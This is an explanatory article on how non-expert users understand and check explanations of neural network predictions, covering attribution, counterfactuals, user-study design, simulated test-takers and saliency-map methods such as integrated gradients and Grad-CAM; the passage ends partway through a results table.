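# How non-expert users understand and check explanations of neural network predictions

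## Predictions, explanations and the people who read them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, into a prediction through a very large number of simple calculations. The prediction is usually just a label, a probability, or a yes or no. Other software can add an explanation, such as a heatmap over the photograph or a list of the facts that counted against the applicant. Explainable AI is the research field that builds and tests these explanations. According to *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), the field began with the expert systems of the 1980s and revived with deep learning, whose models even specialists find hard to interpret.

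Many people who receive explanations have no technical training, and some are legally entitled to them. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing as too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the assessment and how, and to challenge the result. Giving the customer the algorithm does not meet that standard. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary readers can understand and challenge a prediction using the explanations that software now produces. Understanding those experiments requires some idea of what a network computes.

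### From features to a prediction

A network works on numbers, so the first step is to turn the input into a list of numbers. Each piece of the input that the model uses is called a feature. Examples are the brightness of a pixel, an applicant's income, and the presence of a word, which a program can write as 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not.

The simplest models multiply each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and add up the results. Teaching slides from Stanford University illustrate this with a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The word "awesome" has a weight of +10, "abysmal" has −10 and "mediocre" has −2. To score a review, the model adds the weights of the words that occur in it and a constant called the bias. A high score gives the prediction "positive", a low one "negative". Models of this kind are called linear. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of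 Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, point out that even when a linear model includes thousands of words, a reader can use the sign and size of one word's weight to answer the question "What if the word had been omitted?"

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and passes the total through a non-linear function, as Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* explains. One common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* defines as max(0, x). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces the score. If there are many possible answers, as in a program that names bird species, the network computes a score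 for each, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction.

Take a network small enough to write on one line. It reads film reviews and looks for two words only. Let a = 1 if the review contains "great" and b = 1 if it contains "superb"; otherwise each is 0. The score is

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

and any score above 0.5 counts as a positive review. The unit inside the brackets starts from a bias of 1, and each word that occurs takes 1 away. ReLU then replaces anything below zero with zero, and the network subtracts what remains from 1. Only four kinds of review are possible:

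| "great" (a) | "superb" (b) | 1 − a − b | ReLU(1 − a − b) | Score f | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | positive |

One word of praise gives the full score of 1, and a second adds nothing. A linear model can't behave like this, because if it gives 0 when both words are absent and 1 when either appears alone, it must give 2 when both appear. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a two-input network with the same function to show weaknesses in the explanation methods of the time, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used a one-input version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review of such methods, still treats a score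 that flattens out as a standard problem case.

Another quantity that comes up constantly in this field is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a feature changes by a very small amount. In the linear review model, the gradient for "awesome" is 10, the same as its weight, whatever else the review contains. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore call gradients the natural counterpart, in a deep network, of a linear model's coefficients. But a ReLU passes small changes on when its total is above zero and blocks them when its total is below, so in a network the gradient for the same feature can differ from one input to the next. For words, the formula also accepts values that no review can have, such as 0.99 of "great".

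### Why the weights do not explain themselves

The weights determine every prediction, but reading them in isolation can mislead because each one affects the prediction only through the steps that come after it. This happens even in the two-word network, where both words have a weight of −1 inside the brackets. A reader who knew linear models would conclude that "great" and "superb" count against a film, but they count in its favour because a later step subtracts the result.

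The size of a weight can mislead as well. If we double every number inside the brackets and halve the ReLU's output, the formula becomes f = 1 − ½ × ReLU(2 − 2a − 2b). The weights on the words are now −2, but each review's score is unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two sets of weights can compute the same function, and that training may produce either one for reasons unrelated to the task.

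Neural networks are also hard to understand because of their scale. A training program sets a network's weights by starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors on known examples. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Each unit connects to thousands of others, and most units seem to serve many unrelated functions.

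Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how many of a language model's weights can be described by a simple rule. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's next-word predictions changed most. For one weight, these places clustered around words such as "called" and "shouted". A second language model then proposed up to 100 simple rules for when the weight matters, and the best rule was tested on new text. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least three quarters of the effect of removing it, restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than a quarter, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text. About 0.4% of the sampled weights passed in Pythia-70m, a small, ordinary language model. In a model trained with about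 99% of its weights forced to zero, 15% of the remaining weights passed. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes there.

Training networks to be readable also has drawbacks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, at a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable, and that keeping it interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains a challenge. Explanation software for the networks people use in practice therefore mostly works on networks that have already been trained. It describes how the output depends on the input rather than what individual weights do, and some of it only needs to run the network on chosen inputs, without access to its internals.

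### Local explanations and lay users

An explanation can cover a whole model or a single case. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls these global and local explanations. The full list of word weights in the Stanford example is a global explanation, since it holds for every review. A note that this review scored well because it contains "awesome", in spite of "mediocre", is a local one. The report also uses "local" for explanations of small groups of decisions, but the word commonly means the explanation of one prediction, which is the kind that matters to a customer without a phone contract.

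A lay user is a person without training in machine learning who reads a model's predictions and explanations. Lay users may be experts in other fields. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates knowledge of the subject, knowledge of data analysis and knowledge of AI, and a person can have plenty of one and none of the others. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes domain experts as users who know their own field deeply but know little about machine learning. *Actionable AI* (2025) divides users differently, with doctors as domain experts and patients as non-experts. Both are lay users by the definition used here, but a doctor can compare a diagnosis with medical knowledge that the patient lacks, so an experiment on one group does not show what the other can do.

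Developers of explanation software are seldom lay users. Ehsan and colleagues argue that developers tend to design explanations as if for people like themselves, and that most explanation tools in use at the time served engineers. They describe the result as a gap between how developers expect people to interpret an explanation and how people actually interpret it.

### Three questions an explanation can answer

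Suppose a review contains both "great" and "superb", and the two-word network labels it positive. A reader who asks "why?" could mean several things.

A reader may want to know which parts of the input mattered, and how much. An attribution gives a number for each feature, such as the words "great" and "superb" in a text. In an image the features are pixels, and the numbers usually appear as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Attribution methods differ in the rule they use to divide the score among features.

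Another question is how the prediction changes when part of the input is removed. To find out, someone can delete the word "superb", run the network again and compare the scores. A deliberate change like this is called a perturbation. Removing a word is easy to picture, but removing part of a photograph requires choosing what to put in its place, because every pixel must have some colour. A black patch is one option, but the network may not have been trained on images that contain one.

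Third, the reader may want to know what would have changed the prediction. A counterfactual explanation gives an altered input, usually as close to the original as possible, that leads to a different prediction. Phillips and colleagues give the everyday example that if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier, you would have caught the train. The Court of Justice of the European Union also had this form in mind when it suggested telling people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. There are often many such altered inputs, and they may not resemble one another, so when a program shows only one, the reader doesn't get to choose among them.

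The questions about removal and about a changed answer sound alike. Asking about removal means choosing a change to the input and finding out how it affects the output, whereas a counterfactual is a change to the input that would produce a chosen output. An attribution involves neither choice and divides credit for the current score among the input features. In a linear model the difference hardly matters, because the same weights determine all three answers. In a neural network the answers can differ, and a reader who mistakes one for another will draw a false conclusion from a correct explanation.

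### True of the model and true of the world

Users can check either the explanation or the prediction. To check the explanation, they need to find out whether the features it names really drove the model's output. Researchers call this property faithfulness, though some prefer correctness or fidelity. Checking the prediction means finding out whether, for example, the film review really is positive or the applicant really would have paid. Phillips and colleagues write that explanation accuracy "is a distinct concept from decision accuracy", and a system can have either without the other.

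Weld and Bansal describe a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The model was a sum of curves that doctors could look at separately. Inspecting the curves revealed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, which was odd because asthma is a lung disease and should raise it. The likely reason was that asthma patients in the data had received prompt and aggressive treatment for their lungs, and the model had no feature for treatment.

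Suppose the model gives a low risk score to a patient with asthma who has had no such treatment, and a panel beside the score lists asthma among the reasons. The panel describes the model accurately, but the prediction is dangerously wrong. The model also gives a low score to a healthy nineteen-year-old without asthma, this time correctly, and the patient recovers. If a faulty explanation program lists "no asthma" among the reasons for that score, the explanation is false even though the prediction is correct, because in this model the absence of asthma raises the predicted risk.

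A doctor would find the false explanation more sensible than the true one. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), clinicians, loan officers and other end users naturally judge a decision by how reasonable its explanation seems. They are comparing the explanation with what they already believe about the world. This comparison cannot establish whether the explanation is faithful to the model. For that, somebody has to test the model itself, for instance by changing the asthma entry and watching the score. The comparison can help with judging the prediction, since a doctor who reads that asthma lowered the risk has good reason to distrust the result. But the doctor's suspicion is useful only if asthma really did lower the score, and a neural network, unlike this model, has no set of curves to check. According to Weld and Bansal, the central conundrum of explaining such a system through a simpler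 one is that the explanation always differs from the way the system works, and the user has to trust that nothing important is hidden.

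## What it means to understand an explanation, and how this is tested

A person can read an explanation correctly, use it to understand the model, or only feel that they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 user studies, treats these as separate outcomes and notes that what people think they understand often differs from what they actually understand. Measured understanding is how well a person does on a test, and felt understanding is how well they say they understand.

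The two-word network from the previous section shows how the three can differ. It labels a film review positive if the review contains "great", "superb" or both. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each look at a review with both words, and the screen shows "Effect of deleting 'superb': 0". This is true, because "great" alone is enough for the full score.

Anna correctly understands from the line that this review would keep its score without "superb". But she concludes that the word never matters, and predicts a negative label for a review whose only praise is "superb". The network would label that review positive. Anna says she isn't sure how the program works.

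Ben misreads the line and thinks the score would drop to 0. But he has looked through a dozen labelled reviews and noticed that either word is enough, so he predicts every label correctly. Because the line seems to conflict with what he noticed, he too says he is unsure.

Carla thinks the 0 is a bad mark and concludes that "superb" counts against a film. Her interpretation and her predictions are wrong, but she is certain that she understands the program.

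Ben understands the model, but not because of the explanation. Researchers who only counted his correct predictions would wrongly credit the explanation for his understanding.

### The tests

The simplest test is a quiz about the explanation itself, with questions such as "How much does the score change if you delete 'superb'?" People who do well can read the display, although some questions only require copying a number from the screen. They may still have learned nothing true about the model, because an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process, as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

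In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts what the model will output, which requires applying what they learned to a new case. A high score shows that they can predict the model's output on inputs of that kind, but they may have done so by answering the question themselves, since a good model is usually right, or by remembering a similar example. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, draws its test questions from a different range than its examples, because within a familiar range a predictor can fill in the gaps between known cases without understanding the model's reasoning. Low scores are also hard to interpret. The survey cites an argument by Zachary Lipton that forward simulation is a reasonable measure only when the model is simple enough for a person to understand.

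In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicts the output after a change to the input, such as deleting both words of praise. This is close to what a refused loan applicant wants to know. A high score shows that the person can tell which changes matter around a particular case, unless they answered from ordinary beliefs. Most people would guess that a higher income helps a loan application, whatever they had seen of the model. Researchers can guard against this by hiding the feature's name. In another version of the test, the person edits the input until the output changes. According to the survey, Arora and colleagues used an editing task and found differences that forward simulation had not revealed.

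Researchers can also ask people to state the model's rule in their own words, or ask narrower questions, such as which features the model uses and whether raising one of them raises the score. A correct answer is good evidence of understanding if the person had to work the rule out from cases. If the explanation stated the rule, the person can answer correctly just by repeating it. These questions may also give no credit to someone who predicts the model's output well but can't put the rule into words.

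There are two kinds of error-spotting tests. In one, people judge whether the model's prediction is factually wrong. A keen birdwatcher can do this without an explanation, by looking at the bird. In the other, people judge whether an output follows from the rule the system is supposed to apply, which requires knowing the rule. Both tests usually use yes-or-no questions, and people can get half of those right by guessing.

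Finally, participants can rate their own understanding by saying how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm", often on a scale from 1 to 7. A high rating shows that people feel they understand, but a clear layout or a confident tone might be enough to produce one. Such ratings are still common. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that written explanations from a language model raised mean perceived understanding of AI visualisations from 3.61 to 3.96, which doesn't show whether actual understanding improved.

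People may feel less sure that they understand an explanation after being tested on it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed non-technical users 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that marked how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. The predictions came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In a supervised study with 40 participants and an online one with 107, people rated their understanding lower after the researchers had tested it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a bicycle or the tides work until someone asks them to explain. Chromik and colleagues suggest that users who know which features a model has, and what those features did in a few cases, can come to think they know how the features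 combine in every case.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was corresponded to how well they understood the information it stated. They rated a plot of the model's decision regions as easy and a description of the model's architecture as hard, and they understood the plot better. A rating may therefore be a fair guide to whether people can read a display, but whether it also indicates that they can predict the model is a separate question.

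### How a study can go wrong

Some explanations reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. LIME, a widely used attribution method, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, and its display can include the predicted probability. A participant who has to predict the output for that same input can read it from the display. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, name three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and for testing.

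Participants can answer many test items using common sense. The network that Hase and Bansal used for film reviews was right about 81% of the time. On an ordinary sample of reviews, a participant who ignored the explanations and correctly judged whether each critic liked the film would match the network's output about 81% of the time. If the researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, that participant would score 50%.

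A third fault is to compare explanations only with each other. This can show which one works best, but the survey points out that it leaves their overall benefit unknown. Measuring that benefit requires a group that sees no explanations. Some researchers also use a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the prediction. Comparing it with a real explanation separates the effect of the content from the effect of having something to look at.

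Letting participants skip items can make a narrow rule look like an excellent explanation, because they may answer only where the rule applies.

Using ratings as evidence of comprehension makes explanations look better than they are. In the survey's table of studies comparing explanations with no explanation, eight studies found that explanations raised felt understanding and three found no clear gain. For measured understanding, eight studies found at least one gain, while seven found no effect or a harmful one. Four studies are counted in both of these last two groups because their results differed by method, type of data or task.

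Even a sound test may be too unlike real use. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared simplified tests with a realistic decision task. The survey concludes from this work that people can prefer different explanations in the two settings.

### The experiment that isolated the effect of explanations

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to avoid the first four faults. It was the first to isolate what explanations add to both forward and counterfactual simulation. They used one neural network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from a table of personal facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

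- LIME showed the five features with the largest estimated effects and their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction would very probably stay the same.
- Prototype showed the most similar known case, along with the features that made it similar.
- Decision Boundary showed a step-by-step series of edits that ended in the opposite prediction, which makes it a counterfactual explanation.
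- Composite combined the other four.

For forward simulation, participants first studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the network's predictions. They then predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs a second time. For counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, its correct answer and the network's prediction, and predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one. The network's prediction changed for half of the edited inputs, so guessing would score 50%.

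The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
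| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped with the income records, and Prototype helped with counterfactual simulation. No method clearly helped with film reviews, where the best average after explanations was 66.47%.

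Even the two successes need some caution. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and Prototype's from about 1 to 18. The table contains twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance if no explanation had any effect. Prototype is itself a network, built to classify by similarity, so its gain may not carry over to explanations of an ordinary network. Everyone answered the same items twice, so practice could have raised some scores, though the many changes near zero suggest that it did little. The wide intervals also mean that some of the other methods may have helped without the experiment detecting it.

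In one example shown to participants, the network labelled the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version began "Mostly just bothers" but kept the funny moment, and the network labelled it positive too. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight to "sucks", which the edit had replaced with a similar word. With LIME or Prototype explanations, participants gave five correct answers out of six, up from three.

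The other review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", was also labelled positive. Changing it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" made the label negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after explanations, and no method improved on the first attempt. Anchor had named "bittersweet" as its condition for a positive label. The rule applies only to reviews containing that word, so it couldn't help predict the label after the edit removed it. LIME had given tiny weights to all five words it showed, including the three that the edit replaced, so its display didn't indicate that changing them would flip the label.

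Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". Composite received one of the highest ratings for the income records, 5.10, although it raised accuracy there by only a third of a percentage point. Hase and Bansal then tested whether people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the edited input correctly. They found no evidence of a link, though a weak one is possible: a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records.

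Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved conditional probabilities and similar ideas. After a screening test and other exclusions, they analysed 2,166 answers from 29 of the students. These students were not typical lay users, and people without their background would probably find the explanations at least as hard.

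### One person, several scores

Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, gave each of 271 online participants three different tests. Participants saw five friends' ratings of ten restaurants and a system's recommendation of one restaurant for the group. Depending on the condition, the system chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating was highest, or the one with the most ratings above 3. These rules are far simpler than a neural network, and anyone could apply them by hand. Some participants received no explanation, some received a sentence giving the reason for the choice, and some received both the sentence and a bar chart.

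After six practice rounds, each participant answered two questions of each type. In the simulation questions, they chose the restaurant the system would recommend. In the counterfactual questions, a multiple-choice form of the editing task, they picked the change that would alter a given recommendation. In the error questions, they judged whether a recommendation was correct. The table shows the share of correct answers.

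| Explanation | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sentence | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Sentence and bar chart | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

The same group would look competent on one test and mediocre on another, partly because some questions were easier to guess. The error questions had two possible answers, while the others had at least four. A common correction is (score − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the score expected from guessing. If we assume four options, the group without explanations gets (0.73 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.64 for simulation and (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64 for error detection, so the apparent advantage of error detection disappears. The corrected counterfactual score is only 0.36, so that test really was harder. Waterschoot and Tintarev suggest that participants had to work through several simulations in a row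 to answer each counterfactual question. Participants did take about twice as long on these as on simulation questions.

Explanations made no significant difference to the overall test score or to felt understanding. The group without explanations did well because people could already work from the ratings and past choices on the screen. A study without that group might have reported 81% accuracy as a success for the sentence. The system's own rule mattered more. Compared with the rule that counted ratings above 3, the lowest-rating rule led to higher test scores and the highest-total rule led to higher felt understanding. Felt understanding also fell after the test, as in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues.

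### Language models as test-takers

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers now give simulation tests to language models instead. *ConSim* (2025) used this approach to compare explanations at a scale that would be hard to reach with people. It presents the results as an approximation and a reason to run human studies, not a replacement for them. It also cites earlier work in which conclusions from simulated users tended to agree with those from real users.

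General research on simulated participants gives reasons to doubt that they can stand in for people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, and the models also disagreed with each other on new questions. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared a simulated participant with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from imitating them accurately. Tests of comprehension add another difficulty because a language model can keep every example in view, whereas some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they had to use it.

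Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that simulated test-takers can do well without relying on the explanation. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that assigns a profession to a short biography. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a test-taker who always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Yet models that saw only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a test-taker must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct prediction. The balancing that Hase and Bansal relied on does not remove this shortcut, because the language models tend to make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

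Explanations added little to these scores. Three of the four language models scored slightly higher with them, and the fourth scored lower. In one comparison, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", but the average score was 0.712 with both. Telling the models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was harder. Poché and colleagues say their results are consistent with the models taking the shortcut of solving the task directly, but do not prove that the models ignored the explanations.

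*ConSim* had replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1" to stop test-takers from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues got around this too, with an "explanation" that only named the predicted profession and so told the test-taker that Class_0 meant "surgeon". This dummy explanation reveals nothing about how the classifier works, but it beat every real explanation method they tested in this setting. They recommend including such a dummy explanation as a check, using more of the classifier's errors, choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, and repeating the test with several language models. Their own test-takers were small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, that did not reason before answering, so stronger models may behave differently.

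Simulated participants may be more useful for improving a test before people take it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines the reasoning that language models produce when they answer a draft question, to check whether the question means the same thing to different groups of people. The answers used as results still come from human participants. Researchers also still use people to test explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, used counterfactual simulation with 28 student volunteers.

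## Gradient-based saliency maps

The simplest saliency map for a neural network is a picture of its gradient. Simonyan and two colleagues at Oxford drew such maps in 2013 for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Later methods changed the calculation to fix faults in these maps, and some of these changes also altered what a bright pixel means.

### The plain gradient map

Take a photograph x₀ and a class such as "husky", and let S(x) be the network's score for that class. The gradient for feature i is

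wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, calculated at x = x₀

Software computes all these numbers in a single backward pass through the network, which starts at the score and works out, layer by layer, how strongly each unit affects it. A colour photograph has red, green and blue values for each pixel, so each pixel has three gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the largest of the three, ignoring whether each was positive or negative, and drew it as brightness. A small change to a bright pixel in their maps would move the score a lot, up or down.

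"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" justifies gradient-based saliency maps by treating the gradients as the weights of a linear model that approximates the network close to one image. The approximation holds only for small changes to the image, but a user who asks whether a dog's ears mattered is probably imagining the dog without ears.

In the two-word network from the first section, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the gradient is zero for both words when a review contains "great" (a) and "superb" (b). The value inside the ReLU is then −1, so small changes to either input don't affect the score. A lay reader who saw neither word highlighted would conclude that neither mattered, although a review without them would score 0 instead of 1. The zeros correctly indicate that the score would stay the same if "great" counted as 0.99 instead of 1, but few readers have that question in mind.

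### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to fix this fault. The method needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of everything, such as a black image or a review with neither word. Software moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies the average by the amount the feature changed:

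IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's score, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice 20 to 300 steps are enough.

For a review with both words and a baseline of (0, 0), a and b both equal α along the path from the baseline to the review. The total inside the ReLU is positive until α reaches 0.5, so the gradient for each word is 1 up to that point and 0 after it. The average gradient is 0.5, so each word gets a credit of 0.5. The credits add up to 1, the difference between the review's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the credits always add up to this difference, a property they call completeness.

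| Review contains | Score | Plain gradient ("great", "superb") | Integrated gradients ("great", "superb") |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| "great" only | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| both words | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the middle row, the ReLU's input is exactly zero, and software usually sets the gradient there to 0. The plain gradient is large only when both words are absent, because only then would a little praise raise the score.

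Credits of 0.5 can also mislead, though they look more sensible than zeros. A lay reader would probably conclude that deleting "superb" would halve the score, but the score would stay at 1. Integrated gradients would also give each word 0.5 in the network ReLU(a + b − 1), which requires both words, and there deleting "superb" would reduce the score to 0. The credits therefore do not show whether the words are interchangeable or both necessary.

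Integrated gradients maps also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the photograph gets zero credit, because its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero. A husky's black nose would stay dark on the map even if the network relied on it.

### SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging the copies' gradient maps. The usual amount of noise is 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The averaged map is easier to look at, but it still describes the network's behaviour only near the original image. In the two-word network, noise of 20% would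 activate the ReLU in about one copy in 5,000, so both words would still score almost zero.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) produces coarser maps for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a grid of numbers that records where its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, uses gradients to calculate how much each grid counts towards the class, adds up the weighted grids, and enlarges the result to cover the photograph. The grids have far fewer cells than the photograph has pixels, so the map shows blurry patches that might cover a dog's head but can't trace details such as its whiskers.

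*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the score itself. LRP starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back through the layers, keeping the total the same in each. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that each feature ends up with a number that counts for or against the class, or one near zero if the feature was hardly involved. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, apart from a scaling factor, the original rules amount to multiplying each feature's gradient by its value. Both words in the example would therefore get zero again. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can also give different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every input.

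Guided Backpropagation, used in one of the experiments below, computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps look like drawings of edges and can miss features that lower the class's score.

### What a bright region means

The meaning of a bright region in a heatmap depends on the method used, which can't be identified from the heatmap's appearance. In a plain gradient map or a SmoothGrad map, small changes to the region would change the score. With integrated gradients or LRP, the region received a share of the score. A bright patch in Grad-CAM shows where patterns that count towards the class occurred.

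A saliency map doesn't show which property of a highlighted region affected the prediction. If a husky's ear is highlighted, the network may have responded to its pointed shape, fur, colour or contrast with the sky. The map may also omit the direction of the effect, as plain gradient maps do when they are drawn without signs. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, add that lighting and contrast can affect a prediction but belong to no particular region, so a map can't highlight them.

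Saliency maps are also usually shown without saying which classes are being compared. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fur texture, which might explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". A reader asking one of these questions can easily take a map made for the other as the answer.

Finally, a saliency map describes only one image. Even in the two-word network, integrated gradients give "great" a credit of 1 when it appears alone and 0.5 when "superb" also appears. A real photograph contains thousands of features that can affect each other's credit, so a reader predicting the network's output for a new photograph has to guess how the credits would change.

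### Can people predict the network after seeing maps?

Early evidence that saliency maps are useful came from their developers. *Grad-CAM* reported that untrained users could use its maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Choosing between two networks is easier than predicting what one of them will do, and by 2020 few researchers had tested whether maps help with the harder task.

Alqaraawi and colleagues ran such a test with 64 people who had a technical background. In each of 14 questions, participants saw a photograph and predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in it, depending on the question. They also saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants were also given LRP maps for these 12 photographs, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about.

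Participants predicted whether the network would detect the animal, and the maps raised their accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). The questions covered six correct detections, four misses and four false alarms. Answering according to whether the animal was in the image would have scored 43%, so participants had learned something about the network, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants did worst on the network's mistakes, getting fewer than half right. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that the maps for misses were nearly blank, because a map can highlight evidence in the image but can't show what is missing.

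Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants were closer to lay users than those in the other image-map experiments described here. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Each person worked under only one condition, so nobody could improve by repeating the test. One group saw placebo maps, which marked visually striking areas and were unrelated to the network.

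There were three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the network had misclassified half of the photographs used. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the three rounds.

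| Map shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
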